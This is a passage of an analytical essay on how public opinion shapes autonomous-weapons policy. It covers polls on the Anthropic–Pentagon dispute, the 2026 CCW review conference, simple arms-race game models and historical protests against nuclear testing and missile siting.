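Polls found more support for Anthropic than for the Pentagon, although few people were following the dispute closely. Morning Consult polled Americans for ITIF the day after Hegseth set the deadline. According to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 67 percent said technology companies have a responsibility to limit how their products are used, even if the government wants to use them differently. Asked to choose between company limits and military access, 53 percent said companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as autonomous weapons, and 29 percent said companies should have to give the military full access.

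But 56 percent had heard little or nothing about the dispute, and only 12 percent had heard a lot. Support for company limits also did not mean that people trusted the companies. When asked whom they trusted most on AI decisions, 14 percent chose AI companies, 14 percent the military, and 22 percent an independent scientific or ethics board. Many people may simply want someone to be able to refuse the government.

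After the designation, Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) reported a survey of 1,541 registered voters, conducted from March 8 to 12. Forty-two percent said that if a company objects to some military uses of its software, the company should decide. Another 23 percent wanted a compromise, and 17 percent said the military should be able to use any important American technology. Change Research then described the dispute and asked which side people were on.

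| Voters | Sided with Anthropic | Sided with Hegseth |
|---|---|---|
| All | 47% | 31% |
| Democrats | 78% | 4% |
| Independents | 60% | 17% |
| Republicans | 14% | 62% |
| Military families | 44% | 35% |

The description probably helped Anthropic a little, because it said that the company's rules were meant to prevent misuse and that Hegseth wanted companies to support national defense "without conditions". A version that mentioned soldiers' lives might have produced a closer result.

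Republicans had been much less united two weeks earlier. Among Republicans in the ITIF poll who knew of the dispute, 44 percent thought penalizing Anthropic was necessary for national security and 39 percent called it government overreach. Between the two polls, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and Hegseth accused it of betrayal. The polls asked different questions of different groups, so they don't measure exactly how much opinion changed. But a move toward Hegseth is what we would expect if Republicans were following their party's leaders. It also meant the administration could punish Anthropic without angering most of its own voters.

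Customers could reward a company for setting limits, but the court cases mainly contain evidence of lost business. Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Those customers were mostly responding to the government's ban, so their behavior is weak evidence of what they thought about autonomous weapons. OpenAI's changes to its agreements are better evidence that companies care about public reaction, since Altman was plainly worried about how the deal looked.

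### What the Pentagon could still obtain

Public sympathy did not keep advanced AI from the Pentagon. In mid-March, the Pentagon was still using Anthropic's products in its operations in Iran while preparing to install other models (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). Michael told reporters that by September 10 it had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other suppliers, and that Maven had switched months earlier (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). In early October, the BBC learned that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026).

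The Pentagon had meant to finish the switch by the end of August, but it took longer because Claude was built into many of its systems. It is harder to tell whether the military ended up with worse tools. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster, but he had a strong incentive to defend the decision. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems. That official mostly blamed features missing from the Pentagon's platform, such as the ability to build AI agents, rather than the replacement models.

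The dispute probably left the next company that wants to set limits with less leverage. Michael called it a mistake to have relied on a single model, and the Pentagon now buys from several suppliers. If four companies could supply a good enough model and each had an independent 50 percent chance of refusing, all four would refuse only about 6 percent of the time. A company that accepts when its rivals refuse wins their contracts, which makes a united refusal even less likely.

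Employees could make such a refusal more likely by organizing across companies. Workers at OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court, but their employers kept selling to the Pentagon.

A company has more bargaining power when its rivals have no equivalent product. In April 2026, weeks after the ban, Anthropic announced it would deploy its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. Senior White House officials discussed working with the company on it, and the National Security Agency had begun deploying it, according to news reports cited by Lin. The government was evidently willing to deal with a company it had called a security risk when it wanted the technology enough. This advantage may not last, because competitors often catch up within months.

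Even if the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's terms, the restraint would have been modest. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy and could not see what the military asked Claude to do, so neither the company nor the public could easily have checked whether the Pentagon was complying. Anthropic also might have dropped its ban on lethal autonomous warfare once its models improved, because it had justified the ban by saying that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Like the Google protest, the dispute was about one company's products, and the Pentagon could develop autonomous weapons with other software.

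Hegseth raised a more basic objection, that elected leaders rather than "unelected tech executives" should decide how the military fights. This is a fair challenge to anyone who sees a company's refusal as the public restraining its government. Anthropic's leaders acted on their own judgment, which happened to match what many Americans wanted, and they could have refused just as easily if most people had wanted the weapons. Some voters in the Change Research survey suggested that Congress should set the rules, which would give the limits a democratic basis and apply them to every supplier.

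### The Martens Clause and the public conscience

Treaty campaigners use public opinion as part of a legal argument based on the Martens Clause. The Russian delegate Fyodor Martens proposed the clause at the 1899 Hague Peace Conference as a compromise, after governments disagreed about the rights of civilians who took up arms against an occupying army. It says that in cases the treaty does not cover, people remain protected by custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of the public conscience. Later treaties repeated the clause, and it also appears in the preamble of the CCW, so the states that discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva have already accepted it.

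Lawyers disagree about the effect of the Martens Clause. On the narrowest reading, it reminds states that customary law still applies when no treaty covers a weapon. Other lawyers use it to interpret unclear rules. On the broadest reading, a weapon can be unlawful solely because it offends the public conscience. Campaigners do not strictly need the broadest reading, because they can cite the clause as a reason for governments to write a new rule.

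Stop Killer Robots and its member organizations use polls to show what the public conscience demands. With the Ipsos surveys, the coalition could point to majorities against autonomous weapons in many countries, including several whose governments resist a treaty. The polls are politically useful because diplomats find it awkward to defend a weapon that most people at home reject. They face several objections as legal evidence.

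Conscience usually means considered moral judgment, but many poll respondents have barely thought about autonomous weapons, and some oppose them only because they expect them to malfunction. Opinion also changes more quickly than law should. If 61 percent opposition made a weapon unlawful, a fall to 45 percent would presumably make it lawful again. Publics in different countries also disagree. In 2020, a majority of Indians favored the weapons. The clause does not specify whose conscience counts or how large a majority is needed.

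Campaigners can reply that their evidence includes appeals from scientists, religious leaders and governments as well as polls. The surveys show that many people have moral objections, but the experiment with two drones suggests that many would accept a weapon that was safer for civilians. A poll majority against the weapons may therefore not reflect a settled moral judgment.

A precedent suggests that a court would give such evidence limited weight. When the International Court of Justice considered the legality of nuclear weapons, campaigners sent it millions of signed "declarations of public conscience". In its 1996 opinion, the court affirmed that the Martens Clause still applied and had proved useful in dealing with new military technology, but it did not conclude that using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in every circumstance. The opinion was also only advisory. For autonomous weapons,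 the clause can restrain a government only if that government chooses to accept the argument.

### The 2026 Review Conference

Governments had a chance to write a binding rule at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from November 16 to 21, 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort. According to the legal news service Jurist, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. If all 98 belong to the convention, they make up about three quarters of its 128 members. But the count does not separate states that support a treaty from those that take the weaker position of being open to negotiations.

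The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons and raised procedural objections. Because decisions required consensus, their opposition was enough to prevent treaty negotiations.

The conference instead told the convention's group of government experts to "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The new mandate goes somewhat further than the group's previous one, which was to formulate elements of an instrument. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, defended the result as a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate, and Stop Killer Robots called the decision diluted.

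Thöni has a point, because diplomats can settle definitions and draft rules while they argue about the legal form, and a finished text would be ready if a major power changed its position. But the same states can block a binding protocol in 2028. Until then, the mandate does not stop any government from developing or deploying autonomous weapons.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW without the states that object, as others did with landmines and cluster munitions. They would get clearer rules sooner, but the treaty would not bind the United States or Russia unless they joined.

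### Which states back a treaty

Public objection does not seem to determine which governments lead the effort for a treaty. None of the seven leading states' publics is listed among the most opposed in the three Ipsos waves, although the surveys did not cover all seven. Russia's public was the most opposed in 2017, yet Russia has done as much as any state to block a treaty. Because Russia is not a democracy, its government's behavior reveals little about how much voters matter elsewhere. Turkey and South Korea are better tests. Their publics were among the most opposed in 2018, but neither country is among the seven. Turkey also abstained in December 2023, when the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4.

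India's position does match opinion at home. Its public was the most favorable to the weapons in all three waves, and its government voted against the 2023 resolution. But India also has a large army and hostile relations with two nuclear-armed neighbors, so it might have voted the same way even if its citizens had objected.

Military interests fit the overall pattern better than public opinion does. Turkey exports armed drones, and South Korea faces a heavily armed neighbor. Among the seven leading states, Austria and Ireland are militarily neutral, Panama has no army, and Belgium can rely on its NATO allies. Brazil and Mexico have large armed forces but no rival likely to invade. None of the seven would give up much by accepting a ban, and all would be safer if stronger states accepted it too.

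This comparison covers few countries and leaves out other influences, such as a tradition of promoting disarmament. The effect of public opinion may also depend on a government's military interests. A government with little use for autonomous weapons gives up little by following its citizens' wishes, while one that expects to fight a well-armed rival has a reason to resist them. If so, public opinion would have the most influence on treaty policy in the states least likely to join an arms race.

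## How a rival's program changes the public's view and the state's choice

Citizens may not want their government to hold back when it expects to fight a well-armed rival. More Americans oppose developing autonomous weapons than support it, but a majority support it if other countries develop them first. A rival's program also makes restraint riskier for the government, so public pressure for restraint weakens just when the government is most tempted to race. Support for limits that would bind both sides is more durable.

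### What Americans say when another country builds first

In spring 2025 Gallup surveyed Americans with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that promotes American competitiveness in AI. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 39 percent supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons for conflicts with other countries and 48 percent opposed it. When asked to suppose that other nations had developed the weapons first, 53 percent supported developing them and 32 percent opposed it.

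On balance, the new supporters had been opponents. Opposition fell by 16 points, a drop of a third, while the share with no opinion barely moved, from 13 to 15 percent. In Horowitz's 2016 experiment, by contrast, favorable arguments seem to have won over mainly people who had been unsure. The new support was not all reluctant, since Axios reported that strong support roughly doubled, from 12 to 25 percent.

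The 32 percent who stayed opposed are about as large a group as the holdouts in the drone experiment, though nobody has tested whether the two groups are the same people. A third of the public is enough to sustain a campaign but too few to win a vote on the issue.

Axios put China in its headline, but Gallup's question mentioned only "other nations". Many respondents may have thought of China anyway. Eighty-seven percent considered it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within two decades. Gallup also presented the foreign programs as fact. In a real debate, citizens would hear about them from officials, including some who would want the weapon.

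*AI on the Battlefield?* reports an experiment in a survey of 2,500 Americans. Respondents were more supportive of autonomous weapons when told that rivals or allies were already developing them. The paper concludes that concern for security can override opposition to a weapon people regard as taboo.

The result for allies fits that conclusion less well, because Americans have little to fear from a British autonomous drone. News of an ally's program may instead make the weapons seem normal, or lead people to think that a respectable government has examined and approved them. If so, opposition could erode as more countries adopt the weapons, even if none of those countries is a threat.

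In the same experiment, competition from other countries did not affect support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. Someone can reasonably want a treaty and also want a weapon in case the treaty fails.

For *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave 1,202 adults a briefing and the strongest arguments for and against a treaty. This avoided the one-sidedness that Carpenter had criticized in Horowitz's work. Between 60 and 64 percent found the arguments against a treaty convincing, including the argument that American restraint could give enemies an advantage. Even so, 74 percent, with little difference between Republicans and Democrats, wanted the United States to work for a treaty that would ban the development of autonomous weapons,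 with an international agency to enforce it.

Support for a treaty banning the weapons had been 81 percent in March 2024, so it may be slipping. It is still much higher than the 32 percent who would oppose an American program after others had started. If both figures describe the same public, at least 27 percent of Americans would develop the weapons if others went first and would also support the treaty. But nobody asked the treaty's supporters what the United States should do if China refused to sign.

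### Racing China or accepting limits

Polls in 2026 asked mostly about AI in general, and Americans usually chose caution over competition with China. In 2025, Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development, while two in ten preferred to move fast to stay ahead of countries like China. That wording made caution seem to have almost no downside. Change Research stated the downside more plainly in its April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters. A majority wanted stricter rules even if the lead in AI might pass to China (Swartz, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). In September, 86 percent of respondents in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development.

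In the Reagan Institute's *U.S. National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2026), 75 percent of Americans were concerned that China might develop more advanced AI than the United States, and 45 percent were extremely concerned. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 percent of respondents rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more out of 10, and treats this as agreement with the White House that the country is in a race for dominance.

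However, a rating of 6 out of 10 is a mild preference. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43 percent considered American leadership extremely or very important and another 34 percent somewhat important. The combined 77 percent is close to RAND's figure, but nearly half of that group chose the weaker answer. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that in October 2026 about 80 percent of respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly less than half said the same about competing with China.

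Fear of China can still lead some people to favor faster AI development. An older poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked about AI policy before and after raising the prospect of China leading in AI. The share who wanted the fastest possible development rose by 14 points to 33 percent, while 50 percent still preferred limits.

Support for limits is weaker when they depend on other governments. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 55 percent of likely voters wanted the United States to coordinate AI standards with its allies and 26 percent did not. Majorities of both parties also wanted export controls to keep AI from adversaries. Many Americans would therefore rather deny China the technology than share rules with it. In a Reagan Institute survey, however, 48 percent favored and 44 percent opposed a trade deal that would ease restrictions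 on selling China advanced technology with possible military uses.

Restraint is harder with weapons than with AI in general, because a rival could use the weapons against a country that held back. None of these 2026 polls asked whether Americans would rather race China on autonomous weapons or accept limits that China also accepted. Americans' preference for caution over a lead in commercial AI may not extend to autonomous weapons, especially since the Gallup respondents became more willing to build weapons when other countries did.

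### Two scares about falling behind

Governments have raced before because people feared a rival's lead that did not exist. In 1909 Britain had more dreadnoughts, the most powerful battleships of the time, than Germany did. The Liberal government wanted to limit naval spending, partly to pay for social reforms. That March Reginald McKenna, the navy minister, told Parliament that Germany was speeding up its shipbuilding and might have 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912.

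The Admiralty asked for six new ships, and some ministers wanted only four. Newspapers and crowds took up the Conservative politician George Wyndham's slogan, "We want eight, and we won't wait." The government agreed to four immediately and ordered four more that summer. Germany had nine such ships by the spring of 1912.

The alarm had some basis, because Germany had arranged contracts for some ships ahead of schedule. But people who wanted a larger British fleet spread and exaggerated it. H. H. Mulliner, who ran an armaments company that wanted more navy orders, had repeatedly warned the Admiralty about expansion at the German gunmaker Krupp. Admiral John Fisher, the head of the navy, supplied information to the newspaper editor J. L. Garvin, who campaigned for the eight ships. The Conservatives used the scare against a government they hoped to defeat.

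The American "missile gap" followed a similar course. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead between continents. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave some of the highest estimates. The columnist Joseph Alsop and Democratic senators, including John F. Kennedy, accused President Dwight Eisenhower of letting the country fall behind.

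Eisenhower doubted that there was a missile gap, partly because of photographs from secret U-2 flights over the Soviet Union, but he could not publish the evidence without revealing the flights. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much more of the country, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 long-range missile launchers. By then Kennedy was president and had already expanded the American missile program, which eventually included 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

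Eisenhower resisted much of the extra spending that advisers proposed after Sputnik, which shows that a president with a strong military reputation can withstand such a scare for a time. But in both countries the loudest domestic pressure was for more weapons, and the people who gave the public alarming figures often stood to gain from them.

A scare about AI weapons would be even harder to disprove. Agents could count battleships in a shipyard, and satellites could photograph missile sites, but neither method can show what a drone's software can do. Bächle and Bareis (2025), in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, point out that it is often unclear which technologies people mean by "autonomous weapons" and what those technologies can do. They argue that people fill the gaps with imagined futures, which can prompt real investment and competition.

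In the Pew survey, 36 percent of Americans thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12 percent thought the United States was, and 33 percent were not sure. Yet the strongest models available to the public in 2026 were American. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump has opposed slowing AI development on the grounds that China would gain an advantage. China may be ahead in some military uses that outsiders cannot see, but voters would have no way to tell a real lead from a false alarm like the missile gap.

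### A race between two states

A simple game, with payoffs invented for illustration, shows how a rival's choice can undo the effect of public opinion. Two states, A and B, each decide whether to race or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. A state that races alone gets 4, because it gains a military lead, and the state that holds back alone gets 1. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2.

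| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by racing whether B holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 1). Racing is therefore A's dominant choice, and B is in the same position. Both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back.

Suppose citizens in both states punish a government for racing. The Gallup survey suggests they would punish it less if the rival were racing too, so let the penalty be 1.5 when the rival holds back and 0.5 when it races.

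| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 2.5 |
| A races | A gets 2.5, B gets 1 | A gets 1.5, B gets 1.5 |

If B holds back, A now prefers to hold back too (a payoff of 3 rather than 2.5). If B races, A still prefers to race (1.5 rather than 1). Both states holding back and both racing are therefore equilibria, meaning that neither state would gain by changing its choice alone. Public opinion has made mutual restraint possible without ruling out a race.

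Suppose only A's citizens can punish their government. B's payoffs return to those in the first table, so B races whatever A does. A can predict this, so it races too. A gets 1.5 and B gets 2, so the opposition of A's citizens has lowered their government's payoff without slowing either state.

A would hold back alone only if the domestic penalty for racing were greater than 1 even while B raced. Citizens would have to object almost as strongly after a rival's program began as before it. A public with a taboo might, but one that behaves like Gallup's respondents probably would not.

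### What trust and verification add

When both publics object, each government's choice depends on what it expects from the other. Let p be A's estimate of the chance that B will hold back. Holding back is then worth 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p, to A. Racing is worth 2.5p + 1.5(1 − p), or 1.5 + p. Holding back is better when p is greater than 0.5, which means A must think B is more likely than not to hold back.

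Two governments whose publics both oppose the weapon could still race, because each doubts that the other's public has any influence. A free press and a parliament that openly debates weapons spending would give a rival some reason to trust that the public does have influence, but the discovery of a secret program would destroy much of that trust.

Verification, or checking what the other side is doing, can raise p by supplying evidence. It can also change the payoffs. If A discovers a violation early, it can respond before B has gained much. This makes cheating worth less to B and restraint less dangerous for A. Suppose inspections reduce the value of racing alone from 4 to 2.8 and raise the value of holding back alone from 1 to 1.4.

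With these payoffs, even a government that faces no opposition at home would hold back if it trusted its rival, since mutual restraint is worth 3 and cheating only 2.8. It would need to be more than 75 percent sure that the rival would hold back, compared with only about 6 percent for a government whose citizens punished it for racing. Good verification could therefore partly make up for a public that has no power, although the government would still need a great deal of trust in its rival.

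Limits on autonomous weapons are unusually hard to verify because an army could change a drone's software after the inspectors left. Inspectors could more easily verify limits on the number of armed drones or on large exercises. They would miss some violations, but they might detect a large buildup early enough to allow a response.

The game also leaves out much of real politics. States choose repeatedly, so they can start cautiously and punish cheating later, which makes cooperation easier. But several states are building military AI, and a promising agreement between two of them can fail because of a third.

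### Whether authoritarian leaders face a cost at home

For the United States, the important question is whether China and Russia resemble the state in the game whose citizens cannot punish it. In Fearon's model, democracies were better able to constrain their leaders, but Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, argued that many authoritarian leaders also answer to an audience, made up of party officials, generals and other insiders who can coordinate to remove them. When Weeks compared international disputes, most kinds of autocracy seemed to make threats as credibly as democracies did. Personalist regimes, in which one ruler controls the insiders' careers and security, were an important exception.

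Russia under Vladimir Putin fits the category of personalist regime well. China has a ruling party with strong institutions, but Xi Jinping has concentrated power and ended the presidency's term limits, so party insiders probably find it harder to punish a leader than they once did. Insiders in either country might also punish restraint more readily than racing, because many of them run the armed forces and security services.

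Ordinary citizens can still matter to such leaders. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe, 2019) reports survey experiments in China on territorial and maritime disputes. Respondents disapproved more of government inaction when it followed an explicit threat to use force, a reaction that resembles an audience cost. But they approved of vague, tough language even when no action followed. They also approved more when the government justified restraint as a way to succeed later.

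These findings suggest that a Chinese government that accepted limits on autonomous weapons could present them as patience and would probably not face serious public anger. But the experiments concern crises in which the public wanted firmness. They are not evidence that Chinese citizens would punish the government for building a weapon, as the game requires them to.

There is little evidence on what Chinese and Russian citizens think about military AI. Majorities in both countries opposed autonomous weapons in the 2018 Ipsos poll, but Chinese respondents were the most supportive in the four-country experiment summarized by Peace Research Center Prague. The Ipsos poll is a poor guide to Russian opinion today, because Russians have since lived through years of a war in which both sides rely heavily on drones.

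It is also unclear how candid the answers are. Robinson and Tannenberg (2019), in *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states*, used a list experiment to measure this in China. They showed one group several harmless statements and another group the same statements plus a sensitive one. They asked each person only how many statements they agreed with, so nobody had to reveal a view of the sensitive one. If the first group agreed with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.6, about 60 percent of people would agree with the sensitive statement. Measured this way, support for the regime was about 25 percentage points lower than when the researchers asked directly.

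Caution of this kind could also make autonomous weapons look less popular than they are. In April 2018 Chinese diplomats in Geneva said they supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them. A nervous respondent later that year could have taken opposition to their use as the safe, official answer. That might explain some of the drop in Chinese support for the weapons between the 2017 and 2018 Ipsos polls. A list experiment about autonomous weapons would help show whether it does.

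The clearest sign that Russia's leaders worry about public opinion suggests that this worry pushes them toward more automation. After Putin ordered a partial mobilization in September 2022, hundreds of thousands of Russians left the country. The government has since preferred to attract volunteers with large payments. Leaders who are afraid to conscript more people have a strong reason to want machines that can replace soldiers.

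### How one-sided restraint could still help

In the game, a state that holds back alone does badly, but the game assumes that the state knows its rival is racing. In Britain's naval scare of 1909 and the American missile scare of the late 1950s, the rival that was supposed to be leading was behind. If the public had demanded evidence before paying for a response, Britain might have built fewer battleships and the United States fewer missiles. Waiting is reasonable when a state is already ahead and a few more months would bring better intelligence.

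A state can also reduce the danger of holding back alone. It could continue research, buy defenses against autonomous drones and keep its remote-controlled drones ready, while refusing to deploy weapons that choose their own targets. If these precautions raised the value of holding back alone from 1 to 1.6, a government facing the domestic penalties in the second table would hold back whatever its rival did, since joining the race would be worth only 1.5. The largest group in the ITIF poll wanted a similar policy of research without deployment. Its main weakness is that a rival may see the research and conclude that deployment is coming.

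Restraint by the leading state could slow its followers as well. Armies copy successful weapons, and a program in one country helps officers elsewhere argue for their own. If the United States fielded autonomous weapons two years later than it could have, some of its rivals would have less to copy and a weaker case for funding. Restraint would not slow a rival that was determined to build the weapons anyway or had already taken the lead.

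When one state shows restraint first, its rival occasionally follows. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy many of its short-range nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet steps about a week later. Conditions for mutual restraint were much better then than they are between the United States and China now, because the Cold War was ending and both leaders were worried about who would control Soviet warheads if the Soviet Union broke apart. Both governments also kept enough long-range missiles to deter an attack, which made the cuts fairly safe.

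One-sided restraint is therefore most defensible when a state could field the weapon later without losing much by waiting. If the first army to deploy autonomous weapons in large numbers could win a war before its enemy caught up, even a short delay might be too dangerous. Nobody yet knows whether the weapons offer such an advantage, and the officials best placed to judge often belong to the organizations that want to buy them.

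## Weapons programs that public opposition stopped, moved or delayed

Public opposition has rarely stopped a government from developing a weapon it valued. More often it has changed where the government tested or based the weapon, or delayed its deployment. Opponents did best when the armed forces had a substitute, such as testing bombs underground instead of in the open air.

Scholars disagree about how much credit protesters deserve. Ford (2025), *Struggling with The Bomb*, quotes the historian Lawrence Wittner's claim that nuclear arms control resulted "primarily from the efforts of a worldwide citizens' campaign". Ford, a former State Department arms control official, rejects the claim and argues that American leaders won their best agreements by resisting protesters' demands. In Knopf (2018), *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf takes a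 middle position, concluding that protest can push a government into arms talks or make one proposal its top priority, but has little influence on the terms. Knopf had protested against nuclear weapons as a student, so one might have expected him to give protesters more credit.

### Radioactive fallout and the 1963 test ban

In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew later died. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago the next year. In 1959 strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, began to appear in American wheat and milk. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes the campaign against testing that grew out of these discoveries. Its leading organization, SANE, published an advertisement showing the pediatrician Benjamin Spock looking anxiously at a small girl. By late 1959, 77 percent of Americans wanted to extend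 a temporary halt in testing.

That halt had begun a year earlier. The Soviet Union stopped testing in March 1958, which put the United States under heavy pressure to follow. President Eisenhower already worried about how the tests looked abroad, and had complained in 1954 that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers" (Burr and Montford 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). Knopf argues that Eisenhower preferred other arms control ideas, but that protest at home and abroad made testing the first priority.

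The halt ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing during a crisis over Berlin. President Kennedy resumed American testing within weeks, and the two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. According to Boyer, American opposition to testing weakened whenever relations with the Soviet Union got worse. Gallup's respondents also became less opposed to autonomous weapons when asked to suppose that other countries had built them first.

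In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. It allowed underground tests because the governments could not agree on inspections. An underground explosion can look like an earthquake on distant instruments, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. They thought 8 to 10 visits a year would deter cheating, and Kennedy would have accepted 5 or 6, but the Soviets offered only 2 or 3.

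The treaty was good for public health because the superpowers stopped adding to the fallout that people had complained about. A later American government study tentatively concluded that fallout from tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. But the treaty hardly slowed the arms race. Boyer reports that the United States carried out more tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before. The comparison exaggerates the increase, since the earlier period included nearly three years without tests. Still, Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped both superpowers develop new weapons by making underground tests routine.

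Public concern then collapsed. The share of Americans who named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64 percent in 1959 to 16 percent in 1965. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, disbanded in 1964 after only 25 attended. The decline in concern was partly reasonable, because relations between the superpowers had improved, but Boyer also thinks that nuclear weapons came to seem unreal once the tests were out of sight. PeaceVoice's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World*, which is sympathetic to the movement, also says that pressure to end testing declined once people stopped worrying about fallout.

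Leaders also had other reasons to want the treaty. Kennedy hoped it would make it harder for China and other countries to acquire nuclear weapons, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had frightened both sides. Ford points out that Eisenhower was willing to give up aboveground tests only after American scientists had learned to test underground. These motives explain why leaders could accept a ban better than they explain why testing came ahead of every other arms control proposal, or why a partial ban was so attractive to elected politicians. The public worried most about atmospheric and underwater tests, and in May 1963, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency, 34 senators proposed that the United States stop them even if the Soviet Union refused a treaty.

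### Missiles that the neighbors did not want

Few Americans objected when the Johnson administration decided in 1967 to build Sentinel, a system of nuclear-armed missiles that would shoot down incoming warheads. Jerome Wiesner, the provost of MIT, remarked that year that the public cared little either way. Opposition grew when the Army began choosing sites in expensive suburbs. Time's *The ABM* reported loud objections from the people who would live beside the missiles.

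The opposition could appear within weeks. In Reading, Massachusetts, a newspaper report in September 1968 and a review of letters to Congress the following January found no organized opposition, according to the U.S. Army's *Today in Space and Missile Defense History*. The mood had changed by the time the Army held a public meeting there on January 29, 1969. Representative Sidney Yates of Illinois told a congressional hearing that year of significant protest in Chicago, Detroit, Seattle and Los Angeles.

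In March 1969 President Nixon renamed the system Safeguard and moved it away from the big cities. The first two sites would protect missile silos in Montana and North Dakota. The system's sponsors hoped opposition would fade once the missiles were in open country, according to a magazine article from that year quoted in the Historic American Engineering Record's *Safeguard*. Some residents of Fargo, North Dakota, objected anyway. In August the Senate approved the system only because Vice President Spiro Agnew cast the deciding vote, according to the history website nuclearabms.info.

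Nixon gave a military reason for the move, saying that no expansion of Sentinel could have protected the cities. That may well have been true, and influential scientists doubted that the system would work at all. But they had these doubts before the protests began, and the government changed the sites only after angry suburban residents complained. According to the National Security Archive, scientists' expertise supported the system's opponents in Congress, who also feared that it would speed up the arms race. Senators from any state could use the scientists' argument, whether or not their own voters were angry about a site.

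The Soviet Union already had a missile defense around Moscow and kept it. In 1972 the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited each country to two sites, and the two governments later reduced the limit to one. The American site in North Dakota closed after operating for only a few months. A dispute over where to put the weapon had come before a real limit on it, but Ford doubts that protest caused the limit, because President Johnson took up the idea of arms talks when few citizens were protesting, and Nixon feared that the Soviet Union was about to pull ahead in nuclear strength. The best evidence that protest mattered, which Ford concedes, is that Nixon needed the treaty to persuade Congress to pay for even a limited system.

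Residents of Utah and Nevada had a stronger reason to object to the MX, a large new nuclear missile. The Air Force planned to move 200 missiles among 4,600 desert shelters, 23 for each missile. Because Soviet planners would not know which shelters held missiles, they would have to aim at all of them. This would protect the missiles by making a thinly populated region one of the main targets in a nuclear war. The Christian Science Monitor's *Mormon opposition raises more doubt on MX siting* put the plan's cost at $34 billion.

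The plan united opponents who seldom cooperated. *Citizen Activists Derail MX Missile System* (van Frank, 2012) lists peace and environmental groups, Native American tribes, ranchers, and people who had lived downwind of earlier nuclear tests. In May 1981 the leaders of the Mormon church, to which about 70 percent of Utah's people belonged, came out against the shelters. Their *First Presidency Statement on Basing of MX Missile* (1981) repeated earlier warnings about the "terrifying arms race". Time's *Mormon leaders protest* noted that the complaint used moral terms but addressed worldly concerns. One opponent told the broadcaster WGBH that people had first objected to the shelters and later came to see the missile itself as wrong.

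In October 1981 President Reagan canceled the planned shelters for the MX missile but kept the missile itself. The Air Force later put 50 MX missiles into existing silos in Wyoming. The Soviet Union made no matching concession and still had more than 300 heavy SS-18 missiles in the mid-1980s.

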